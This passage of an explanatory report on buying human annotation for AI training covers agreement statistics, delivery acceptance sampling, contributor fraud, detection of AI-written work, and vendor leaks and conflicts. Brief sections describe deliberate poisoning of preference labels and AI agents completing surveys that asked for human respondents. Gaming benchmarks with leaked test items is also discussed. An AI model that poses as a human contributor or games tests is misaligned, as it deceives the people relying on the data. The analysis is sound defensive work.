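A reward model trained on the filtered HelpSteer2 data picked the better answer in 88.8 percent of cases on a standard test. The same base model scored 66.1 percent when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rating per answer. HelpSteer2 also used better answers and different prompts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone.

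NVIDIA used similar rules for its later collection, so the weighted kappa of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* covers only the ratings that passed them. Annotators from Scale AI mostly judged one answer clearly better, while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better". The vendors may have trained their people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A client can find out which explanation is right by giving both vendors the same items.

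### Disagreement worth keeping

*Diverging Preferences* examined all the HelpSteer2 ratings, including those the filter had removed. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 24 percent of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then looked for causes of disagreement in a sample. The length or detail of the answers contributed in 44 percent of cases, their format in 32 percent, and an unclear prompt in 22 percent. Errors in the answers contributed in 24 percent, since some annotators had missed them or minded them less.

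The sample was small, and kappa between the researchers who classified the causes was only 0.58. Still, the results suggest that most of the disagreement did not come from careless work. Wang and colleagues also recognized that ratings can reflect individual preferences, which is partly why they allowed differences of up to two points.

Combining annotators' ratings removes their disagreement from the reward model's training data. One reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.22 points apart when they did not, so it favored one answer nearly as strongly when people were divided. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to satisfy one group of users at the expense of another. Training on every individual rating did not solve the problem. Reward models that predict a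 range of scores for each answer were better at identifying the pairs that divide people.

A client should therefore ask for every individual rating, including the excluded ones, and for agreement figures from before and after filtering. A specialist can then sort a sample of the excluded ratings by whether they came from mistakes, unclear rules or differences in taste, as in the pilot. The filter is working as intended only if most of the excluded ratings came from mistakes.

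### Free writing

Percentage agreement doesn't work for translations, summaries and other free text, because two people almost never write the same words. Alpha can still work if the distance between two texts can be measured sensibly. For translations, Braylan and colleagues based this distance on how many word sequences two texts share, and compared translations of the same sentence with translations of unrelated sentences.

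The resulting numbers are hard to interpret. If translations of the same sentence are 0.6 apart on average and translations of unrelated sentences are 0.9 apart, alpha is 0.33. That would be a poor score for simple labels, but the translators may all have done good work and chosen different words. The acceptable level varies between tasks and distance measures, so Braylan and colleagues propose reporting the share of same-item distances that are clearly smaller than chance would produce. In one of their examples, translations of the same sentence varied widely but were rarely as far apart as translations of unrelated sentences.

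This approach suits translation, where every good version has to express the same meaning, but not essays, new benchmark questions or emails like those in the PLLuM project, where good answers can differ in content as well as wording. The distance between two texts also doesn't show whether either is correct.

For such work, it makes more sense to measure agreement between reviewers. Two people can independently judge whether each email answers the request, follows the language's conventions and contains any false statements, and the vendor can calculate kappa for each verdict. The vendor needs to report both kappa, which measures how reliable the review is, and the share of emails that pass, which measures how good the writing is, because two reviewers can agree perfectly that half of the emails are bad.

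### Accepting or rejecting a delivery

Before paying, the client can check a random sample of the delivery against its own definition of a fault. If it checks 60 items and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a large delivery with that rate yields a clean sample about one time in twenty (0.951⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes the checker notices every fault. If the checker catches only 70 percent of them, that upper limit rises to 7.0 percent.

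In acceptance sampling, the client checks *n* items from a delivery and accepts it if at most *c* of them are faulty. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) adapted this method from manufacturing to labeled data in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. The client and contractor first agree on a fault rate that should pass and a higher one that should fail. They then choose *n* and *c* to limit both the chance of rejecting good work (the producer's risk) and the chance of accepting bad work (the consumer's risk).

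The simplest rule is to check 50 items and allow no faults. A delivery with 5 percent faults passes about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077), which the client may tolerate. But the test also rejects 39 percent of deliveries with only 1 percent faults, which is very hard on a good vendor. Larger samples that allow a few faults are fairer.

| Rule | Accepts a delivery with 5% faults | Rejects a delivery with 1% faults |
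|---|---|---|
| Check 50, allow 0 faults | 8% | 39% |
| Check 100, allow 2 | 12% | 8% |
| Check 200, allow 5 | 6% | 2% |

These figures apply when the delivery is much larger than the sample. A delivery of only 1,000 items with 5 percent faults passes the first test slightly less often, about 7 percent of the time.

Each rule applies to a single attempt. If a vendor resubmitted an unchanged delivery with 5 percent faults and the client drew a fresh sample of 50 each time, the delivery would have a one-in-three chance of passing within five attempts. The client can guard against this by requiring a review of the whole delivery after a failed sample.

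A client can save effort by checking items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a collection of news text with labeled names, in which 6.4 percent of sentences contain an error. Under a rule that should accept datasets with 1 percent errors and reject those with 3 percent, a fixed sample needed 585 sentences, while checking one at a time took about 92 on average. The saving is smaller when the error rate lies between the two limits. A collection of film reviews with 2.0 percent errors needed about 462 checks instead of 682.

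Estimating the actual fault rate takes more work than deciding whether to accept. If the true rate is 5 percent, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 200 still gives 2.75. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18 percent of publications on human-labeled datasets reported an error rate.

Checking finished labels also doesn't reveal missing ones. In *LLM_annotate*, Rosenbusch (2026) had a language model list what characters do in *The Simpsons Movie* and which traits their actions show. Of 100 random entries, 95 were correct, with an interval from 89 to 98 percent. Rosenbusch notes that this does not count actions the model overlooked. To find those, someone has to annotate a random set of scenes from scratch and compare the results. For rubrics, a reviewer can find missing criteria by listing the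 expected ones first.

A random sample can also hide where the faults come from. If 20 contributors each wrote 50 of the 1,000 items in a delivery, and one got all 50 wrong while the others made no mistakes, the overall fault rate is 5 percent. A sample of 60 would contain about three of that person's items, which could look like unrelated mistakes. The client should require an anonymous contributor identifier on every item, list the faults by contributor, and check more work from anyone on the list.

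## Spam, false identities and machine-written submissions

A contributor who gets every item wrong may have misread the guidelines, which retraining can fix. Others never try to follow the guidelines and instead guess, work under someone else's name or have a chatbot do the task. A vendor that mistakes these contributors for confused beginners will keep paying them.

### The Bulba program at Scale AI

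Scale AI's Bulba Experts program was meant to have specialists in many fields train Google's AI systems. Blum reported on the program for *Inc.* magazine in *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*, using internal Scale documents and interviews with former contractors. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The Scale documents define spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

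Former contractors told Inc. that Scale paid many of these people because it could not catch them all. Some it did catch came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former Remotasks manager in charge of approving contributors' work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked. The manager also recalled that the department assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. Internal memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool intended to detect ChatGPT's writing.

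Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies. He said the documents show that Scale had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers.

Osborne's reply doesn't contradict the claim that spammers got paid, since a vendor can pay for an item and then discard it. The documents concern what contributors submitted, and the data Google received depends on how much of the spam Scale removed. If 10 percent of submissions were spam and Scale caught nine in ten, about 1 percent of the delivered items would be spam. If it caught only half, about 5 percent would be. Neither the share of submissions that were spam nor the share of spam that Scale caught is public. Inc., in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data. Answering that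 question would require the delivered items, with contributor identifiers, and the results of any checks Google made on them.

### Forms of fraud and their traces

Each kind of fraud tends to leave a different trace, but nearly every trace also has an innocent explanation.

| Form | Typical trace | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Answers given faster than anyone could read; agreement near chance | Easy items, or unclear guidelines |
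| Rented account | Login from a new device or region; a change in style after the entry test | Travel, or a new computer |
| False credentials | Elementary mistakes in the claimed field | A task outside the person's specialty |
| Pasted model output | Long pasted passages; similar wording from different people | Drafting in another program |
| Collusion with a reviewer | One reviewer approves nearly everything that others return | A reviewer who is lenient with everyone |

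Random answers are the easiest to catch. On 20 yes-or-no items with known answers, someone who guesses has about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more right, while someone who is right 90 percent of the time has about a 99 percent chance.

A vendor can detect collusion only by comparing reviewers. Suppose most reviewers return three in ten of a contributor's items, but one reviewer approves 30 in a row. If that reviewer applied the same standard as the others, the chance of this would be about 1 in 44,000. The quality lead should then check how the reviewer treats other contributors' work. Assigning reviewers at random, as the Continual Learning Exam does, makes collusion hard to arrange.

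Rented accounts are harder to recognize because the work may be good. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts for Scale's Outlier platform. Outlier's pay rates vary by country, so a Spanish or American account is worth more than a Kenyan one. The owner lends an identity, somebody elsewhere does the tasks, and they split the pay. One man said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half the pay.

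The reporters posed as a Spanish resident and let a man with a Kenyan phone number start opening an account in that name. He used a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a household's internet connection, so that a login from Nairobi looks like one from Madrid. The reporters stopped when Outlier sent a code to the Spanish phone and asked for a photo ID, so they didn't learn whether Outlier would have approved the account. Another seller took $100, demanded $50 more and never handed over the account, so some of these advertisements are themselves scams.

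Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real or fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them.

A man who said he managed a team of Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and uses behavioral signals to detect fraud. A team with 40 accounts can inflate agreement scores. If three of the accounts receive the same item, one person can supply all three supposedly independent labels, and the client sees perfect agreement.

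Excluding whole countries does little against this trade and may increase it. Gold reported for Computerworld that Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch suggests that this may be why so many of the people offering to work on other people's accounts were Kenyan, since they knew the work and had no legitimate way to get it.

### How many contributors use AI

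In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts. A detector trained for that task classified between 33 and 46 percent of the 46 summaries as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that the team found a rate of about a third a few weeks later among 161 workers on Prolific, a platform for academic studies. Nobody had told these workers not to use AI, and summarizing is easy to do with a chatbot.

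Recent figures for suspected AI use depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. In the basic version of the survey, 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk met at least one of these criteria. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. It also doesn't show a fall from the earlier figure of a third, because the task and detection method were different.

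Everyone in that survey had an approval rating above 98 percent on their platform, so a high rating is no protection. The likely reason is that AI-assisted submissions are "routinely approved", according to the full title of *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026).

Vendors' contributors earn more than survey participants and go through more screening, but their tasks take hours and their time limits can be tight. The evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

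Some contractors use language models because they are poorly managed, and dismissing them would not fix that. In Brazil, contractors classifying content for Meta through the vendor Appen turned to ChatGPT because they were under pressure and lacked adequate guidelines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*.

### What machine-written work does to the data

A reviewer who looks only at quality may prefer machine-written submissions. In the Prolific study, summaries that the detector classified as machine-written kept 40 percent of the important keywords from the abstract, compared with 31 percent for the others, and were much more similar to one another.

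The sameness of AI-written answers matters when the client is paying to learn what people think. Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical suspected AI answer covered four themes and the typical human answer only one, but requests for deletion were nearly three times as common in the human answers. Someone reading the AI answers would find them thorough and underestimate how much people care about deletion.

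When annotators use a chatbot to choose preference labels, the client pays a specialist's rate for the chatbot's opinion, and the reward model learns to score answers as the chatbot would. Suppose 30 percent of annotators ask the same chatbot which of two answers is better, and three annotators label each pair. On about 22 percent of pairs, at least two of the three will submit the chatbot's choice, which then wins the majority vote. Agreement goes up, and methods that estimate reliability from agreement will rate the chatbot's users highly, just as they overrate an annotator who copies a colleague.

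If the writer of a benchmark question takes the answer from a model, the model's mistakes enter the answer key, and other models gain points for making the same mistakes.

Machine-written text is sometimes acceptable. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who work with language data. Of the 120 who answered the question about AI help, about half could accept some, most often to polish grammar. A client can allow the same if contributors declare it, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards which items contain a person's judgment.

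### Detectors and the base rate

A detector is a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues got good results from one they trained on their own task, but the commercial detector GPTZero flagged only six of ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT.

Contributors can also make AI use harder to detect. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance when an AI agent took on a particular respondent's persona and completed the whole survey. Combining several behavioral clues was, on average, 14 percentage points more likely than the best existing detector to rank a machine's response as more suspicious than a person's.

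Even a good detector accuses many honest people if few contributors use AI. Suppose it catches 90 percent of those who do and wrongly flags 5 percent of those who don't. For 1,000 contributors, the results would be:

| Share using AI | AI users flagged | Honest workers flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 8% | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| 84% | 756 | 8 | 1% |

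The last two rows roughly match the rates that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The detector is the same in each row, so a vendor can't judge from its error rates alone how far to trust a flag. A seller's claim that 97 percent of flagged texts were machine-written may come from a test on mostly machine-written texts.

Repeated checks increase the risk of dismissing an honest contributor. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written submissions, and the vendor checks 20 submissions from each person and dismisses anyone flagged once, an honest contributor has a 64 percent chance of dismissal, assuming the false alarms are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that mistakes someone's formal style for machine writing will flag that person repeatedly. Five flags against one contributor may therefore be weaker evidence than five independent flags would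 be.

OpenAI's projects tell reviewers not to use GPTZero or similar detectors because they are unreliable, according to instructions that Cox obtained. Reviewers are told to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. People also make mistakes when judging this. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters and the copy-and-paste rules disagreed about 17 of 199 participants, and nobody knows which was right.

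### Monitoring what contributors do

Recording keystrokes has a large advantage over detectors because it doesn't depend on a person's writing style. A single paste is weak evidence of machine writing, since about 31 percent of participants in Xu and Malkin's study copied or pasted something at least once. Copying a question and then pasting a long answer is stronger evidence. But people who draft in a word processor can be wrongly suspected, and retyping an answer from a phone leaves no paste.

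Other signals did worse. Switching between browser tabs produced many false alarms and many misses. Speed was no help either. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written responses used speed as a sign of AI use. On the Prolific summaries, however, workers who admitted to using AI did take 22 percent less time than those who didn't.

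When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 percent of participants probably still used AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. The keystroke record was missing for about 14 percent of participants, perhaps because they had disabled the code that blocked pasting. Blocking also deprives a vendor of paste records that could help it detect AI use. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving paste enabled and recording it.

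Vendors often go further and record the screen. Outlier workers told The Guardian that a program called Hubstaff could take screenshots of the websites they visited (*Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*). A source at Scale said the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately, not to actively monitor them. Screenshots can show a chatbot open in another window but not one on a second device, and they may capture a contributor's private messages. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under European data protection law over tracking and biometric checks on Outlier (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). A client should find out what its vendor records and whether the contributors have been told.

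AI agents that operate a web browser can submit answers without a person pasting them in. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey. Gemini's refused every time. Claude's often completed the ordinary version but refused in all 30 runs when the first page asked for answers from real people, and Perplexity's completed that version in 7 of 30. Claude's agent typed without producing keyboard events, which can help detect it. A request for human answers is easy to add, but it will stop only agents built to respect it. Contributors can also run agents that no company controls, and *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that these weaken existing defenses.

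### Interviews and test items

An identity check or interview at sign-up confirms who opened the account, but the owner can later give the password to someone else. A short video call during the project, in which the contributor explains an item they submitted that week, would test identity and understanding. It would also expose some people with false credentials, because a real tax lawyer, for example, can usually explain why an answer is right. These calls take staff time, so a vendor would probably have to limit them to a random sample of contributors and those already under suspicion.

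A video can also help tell AI agents from people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 experiment in which 98 percent of Prolific participants and only 17 percent of AI agents passed a video-based attention check. A person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot to write the answers would also pass.

Known-answer items have the same weakness. They catch guessing, but a contributor who relays a capable model's answers may score higher than an honest one. They can still catch the carelessness that often goes with AI use. Xu and Malkin included a reading question that every chatbot they tried got right, but only 67 percent of suspected AI users answered it correctly, against 91 percent of the rest. The suspected users who got it wrong may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the other questions. The question would have been poor grounds for dismissal,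 because 14 of the 29 people who failed it were not suspected of using AI.

Open questions with no right answer gave better clues. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. A vendor could adapt this by including items on which popular chatbots are known to make a peculiar mistake that a specialist would not. A contributor might make one such mistake without copying, but one who makes five is very likely copying. The vendor would have to replace these items as the models improve.

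Asking people not to use AI has some effect. In a second experiment with 720 Prolific workers, AI use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 percent when the team asked them directly not to use it and showed the text as an image. However, workers who got the direct request wrote summaries that kept fewer keywords. Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI is less reliable. Of 31 workers whose behavior clearly pointed to AI, 11 admitted it.

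### The cost of false accusations

In 2025 Business Insider found a list of nearly 1,000 contractors "mistakenly banned" from Scale AI's platforms, among project files that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* also covers the episode. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the number of justified bans is unknown and the list includes only mistakes that Scale noticed. Each person on it lost access to paid work, and the projects lost workers who had done nothing wrong.

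Academic researchers face the same choice on a smaller scale. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI-written responses, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. Only five had used an automated detector, so most of these decisions must have been based on style, speed or other disputable signs.

A second, different test before any dismissal would spare most of the honest contributors who were flagged. In the 8 percent row of the table, 118 people are flagged, 46 of them honest. If the vendor asked each to explain one of their own items on a call, and 90 percent of the AI users but only 10 percent of the honest people failed, about 65 AI users and 5 honest people would face dismissal. The honest share would fall from 39 percent of those flagged to 7 percent of those facing dismissal.

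The vendor can hold back the suspect items in the meantime and still pay for the rest of the person's work. Deciding what to tell the accused is harder. OpenAI's reviewers must not reveal why they suspect AI, because people who know the signs can hide them. That is a sensible general rule, but someone told only of concerns about "authenticity", the word in a termination letter that Cox saw, has no specific allegation to answer. A senior reviewer who sees all the evidence and hears the contributor's explanation can decide an appeal without publishing the list of signs.

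### Deliberate poisoning

A few contributors want to make the model worse. One who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. They doubted this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

A single malicious contributor has little effect on ordinary preference data. If nine in ten careful readers prefer one answer and one contributor out of 500 reverses every choice, the share preferring that answer falls from 90 to 89.8 percent, and the gap in reward scores falls from 2.20 to 2.18. Someone who always picks the worse answer is also easy to find, because they agree with others far less often than chance would predict.

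Sabotage is more dangerous when one person supplies most of the data on a narrow subject, because there are few other labels to outweigh theirs. A saboteur who labels everything else normally would also keep a good overall agreement score. The vendor can limit how much of any one topic a contributor handles and have other people label a share of the same items. If the vendor discovers sabotage after delivery, the client can use the contributor identifier on each item to find and remove that person's work.

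## Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

A contributor can harm a client without submitting bad work. Contributors and the vendor's staff have to see material that the client wants to keep from its competitors, and some vendors have their own reasons to favor one client over another.

An annotator who compares two answers from an unreleased model learns how good that model is, and perhaps who made it, since chatbots often name their maker when asked. Annotation guidelines describe how the client wants its models to behave, often in more detail than the client's public documents. An order for data can reveal a model's weaknesses, because developers tend to buy data on subjects their models handle poorly. Test items and answer keys are especially sensitive, because a developer that trains on them can raise its model's test score without improving the model.

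Vendors usually have contributors sign confidentiality agreements, and many hide the client behind a code name. These measures become less effective as a project grows. If each of 1,000 contributors independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something confidential, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent. Rented accounts add to the risk because the person using one may never have signed an agreement.

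### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had been managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents totaling thousands of pages. According to TechRepublic, they included labeled audio clips for Meta, information on at least ten xAI projects, and at least seven confidential manuals that described faults in Google's chatbot Bard. Scale had tried to conceal the clients' names, but some files still showed Google's branding. Other files listed contributors' private email addresses beside labels such as "low quality" and "cheating".

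With open links, a vendor doesn't have to add and remove people one by one as thousands join and leave a project. But it can't withdraw one person's access without closing the document to everyone, and it has no reliable list of who has read it. Google renamed Bard in February 2024, so the manuals had probably been open for more than a year.

Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. A stranger, or a contributor who typed in the wrong window, could have changed a rule that hundreds of people were following. The client would then have received labels made under instructions it had not approved.

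Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it manages. That keeps out new readers but doesn't recover copies already saved. Nothing published shows that a competitor read the files.

The usual control is to give each person a named account that gives access only to their current project and expires when they leave the project. The vendor can then see who opened what. But somebody has to keep the list of accounts up to date, and a manager who must restart a project overnight may go back to sharing a link. A client can check for this by opening the project's links in a browser that isn't logged in. Named accounts also can't stop a contributor from photographing the screen.

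### The breach at Mercor

The intruders reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM to steal passwords and access keys to other systems. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which cites SecurityWeek, the attackers used a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials to publish two malicious versions, which were available for only about 40 minutes.

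Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contributors, gives a much longer period for the intrusion itself. The malware gave someone access to some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30, and that person downloaded data. The periods probably differ because stolen credentials can still work after the malicious package is removed.

It is less clear what the intruder took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to contain Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims.

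Mercor (2026) said in a June 25 statement that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people, a large group even though it would be less than 1 percent of the experts.

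Mercor also said that the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have contributors work on the customers' own platforms. This implies that the breach affected some customer information and that other customers' work was on Mercor's systems. Mercor gave each customer its own findings privately, so the public evidence shows that someone stole contributors' personal data, but not that any developer's training methods or test items were exposed.

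Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the data breach, a spokesman confirmed to The Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026, *USA*). It later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also attributes Mercor's loss of Meta's work to the breach. OpenAI continued its current projects while it checked whether its training data had leaked. Anthropic was also investigating, The Next Web reported, but declined to comment to the Journal.

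Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with the company over the previous few months. This can't be true of Meta, which had paused its work by early April, so Mercor presumably doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. The claim is more plausible for the others. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's top customers, and reports that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70 percent higher than in all of 2025. But nearly half of that period came before the breach, and clients may have stayed because they couldn't quickly find the same specialists elsewhere.

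By late April contractors had filed at least seven class actions, which allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative. The screenshots should also concern clients, because software that photographs a contributor's screen will also photograph the client's tasks. Even if a client keeps every item on its own platform, the vendor's monitoring records may contain copies. The vendor could delete screenshots after settling each week's pay, but it would lose evidence it might need in a dispute over fraud.

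Mercor has since audited the outside software it depends on, hired independent testers to attack its systems, and begun to change its access keys regularly. Changing keys limits how long a stolen one works, but if a company changes them every 30 days, a key stolen at a random moment still works for 15 days on average, more than twice as long as this intrusion lasted. Keys that open only one client's project would limit the damage until the stolen key is replaced.

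### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A vendor can also lose clients' trust without any leak. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which then worked for several of Meta's competitors. The shares carried no votes, but Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, went to Meta to help lead its work on advanced AI and kept a seat on Scale's board.

Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. Reuters also reported that Microsoft was pulling back from Scale, though neither Google nor Microsoft confirmed the reports. OpenAI had already begun to reduce its orders. Scale maintained that it had not changed how it protected customers' data.

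No published evidence shows that Meta obtained another client's data through Scale, but clients had good reason to worry because they couldn't check. Wang had run Scale while Google was ordering data to correct its models' faults, and he would still know what those faults were after leaving. Any competitor of Meta that stayed with Scale would also have increased the value of Meta's investment.

Vendors usually respond to such a conflict by separating teams. The people who serve one client can't open another client's files, and they have their own managers and reviewers. This helps with ordinary staff, but senior executives, finance staff and system administrators usually work across the whole company. Separate teams also provide little protection if anyone with the link can open the documents, as Business Insider found at Scale that same month.

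A contract can require the vendor to announce a change of ownership, to let the client leave without penalty and to delete the client's material. The client can't easily verify the deletion, and finding and training replacements may take months. Large developers can reduce that delay by using several vendors at once, although each additional vendor is another possible source of leaks.

### Similar items for several clients

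Mercor presents its work for many clients as an advantage. Foody writes that AI laboratories and other businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that what Mercor learns from one group improves its work for the other. Much of this is harmless. A vendor that learns how to interview actuaries for one client should be free to use that skill for the next.

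The line is harder to draw for the items themselves. Suppose a lawyer writes 50 rubrics on contract disputes for one developer, whose staff correct the first 20. A month later a rival orders rubrics on the same subject, and the vendor assigns the same lawyer. The lawyer copies nothing, but the rival benefits from corrections that the first developer paid for.

Mercor's plan to win Chinese model developers as clients has drawn public criticism. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Foody rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping Chinese clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics would gain if clients left Mercor, so their word alone is weak evidence. The merit of their criticism also depends on what Mercor sold. Reselling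 items that OpenAI had ordered would probably break a contract, but asking the same experts for new ones might not.

Reuse can also distort a benchmark even when nobody has stolen anything. For example, contributors might write a 200-question test after writing close variants of 30 of its questions as training data for developer A. If A's model gets 90 percent of those 30 right and half of the rest, it scores 56 percent. An equally capable model from developer B, which never bought the variants, scores 50 percent, and readers would mistake the six-point difference for better reasoning by A's model.

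The contract should state who owns the items, whether the vendor may sell variants of them, and how long a contributor must wait before writing on the same subject for a competitor of the client. A long wait protects the client but is less fair to a specialist who depends on the income, and the vendor may have few other specialists to assign.

Software can compare new items with everything the vendor has already sold, but this requires keeping all the clients' items in a single store. That store undermines the separation between teams and would be a far more valuable target for an intruder. The software would also miss a question that tests the same idea in different words. And because contributors often work for several vendors, as the screenwriter Fowler did, no vendor can see everything that one person has written.

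Contributors may also submit material containing other companies' secrets. The suit described by Bindley alleges that Mercor trained clients' models on materials that other companies might own. A banker asked for a realistic forecast can easily start from one on an employer's computer. Vendors can require contributors to declare that they have the right to submit each file, but vendors then have to trust that the declaration is true. Basing tasks on invented companies, as Mercor's teams do, reduces the temptation to reuse real files but makes the tasks somewhat less realistic.

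### Vendors that publish benchmarks

Scale AI runs public leaderboards, and Mercor publishes the APEX benchmarks. Both sell training data to developers whose models they rank. A vendor in this position could favor its best customers, though a ranking that looked rigged would soon lose its value as advertising. A less obvious risk is that the vendor could choose to test skills for which it can sell training data. For example, if models do poorly on its investment banking benchmark, it already has bankers who can write data to train them.

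Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* is an example of reasonable research by a company with such an interest. It uses a language model to match prompts from 29 benchmarks with the tasks that make up American occupations, and counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this measure, 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task, and Americans spend about 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor makes its money by filling such gaps and hopes to help fill these.

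The selection rules affect the result. Mercor normally includes only benchmarks with at least 25 public tasks. It makes an exception for its own APEX benchmarks because it can read their unpublished prompts, but not for other companies' private benchmarks. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, that it can't easily estimate by how much, and that the results are provisional. Leaving out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered may lower coverage further. The main finding could well hold with a longer list, but someone who doesn't sell benchmarks should repeat the count.

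A vendor can have one group of contributors write test items and another write training data. This is practical for school mathematics, but in a field where the vendor can find only a dozen qualified people, it may have to choose between using the same people for both jobs and having too few for either.

Keeping test questions private also helps, but a developer can record them when someone tests a model on the developer's servers. When Scale launched its leaderboards in 2024, it said it would list a model only the first time its developer encountered the questions. This rule removes the advantage of having seen the questions, but Scale then needs new ones to test the same developer's next model fairly, which makes the two models' scores harder to compare.

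Readers could judge these conflicts better if every leaderboard stated which of the ranked developers buy data from its publisher. Confidentiality agreements often prevent vendors from naming their clients, so a client that wants trustworthy benchmarks may have to let its vendor disclose the relationship.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

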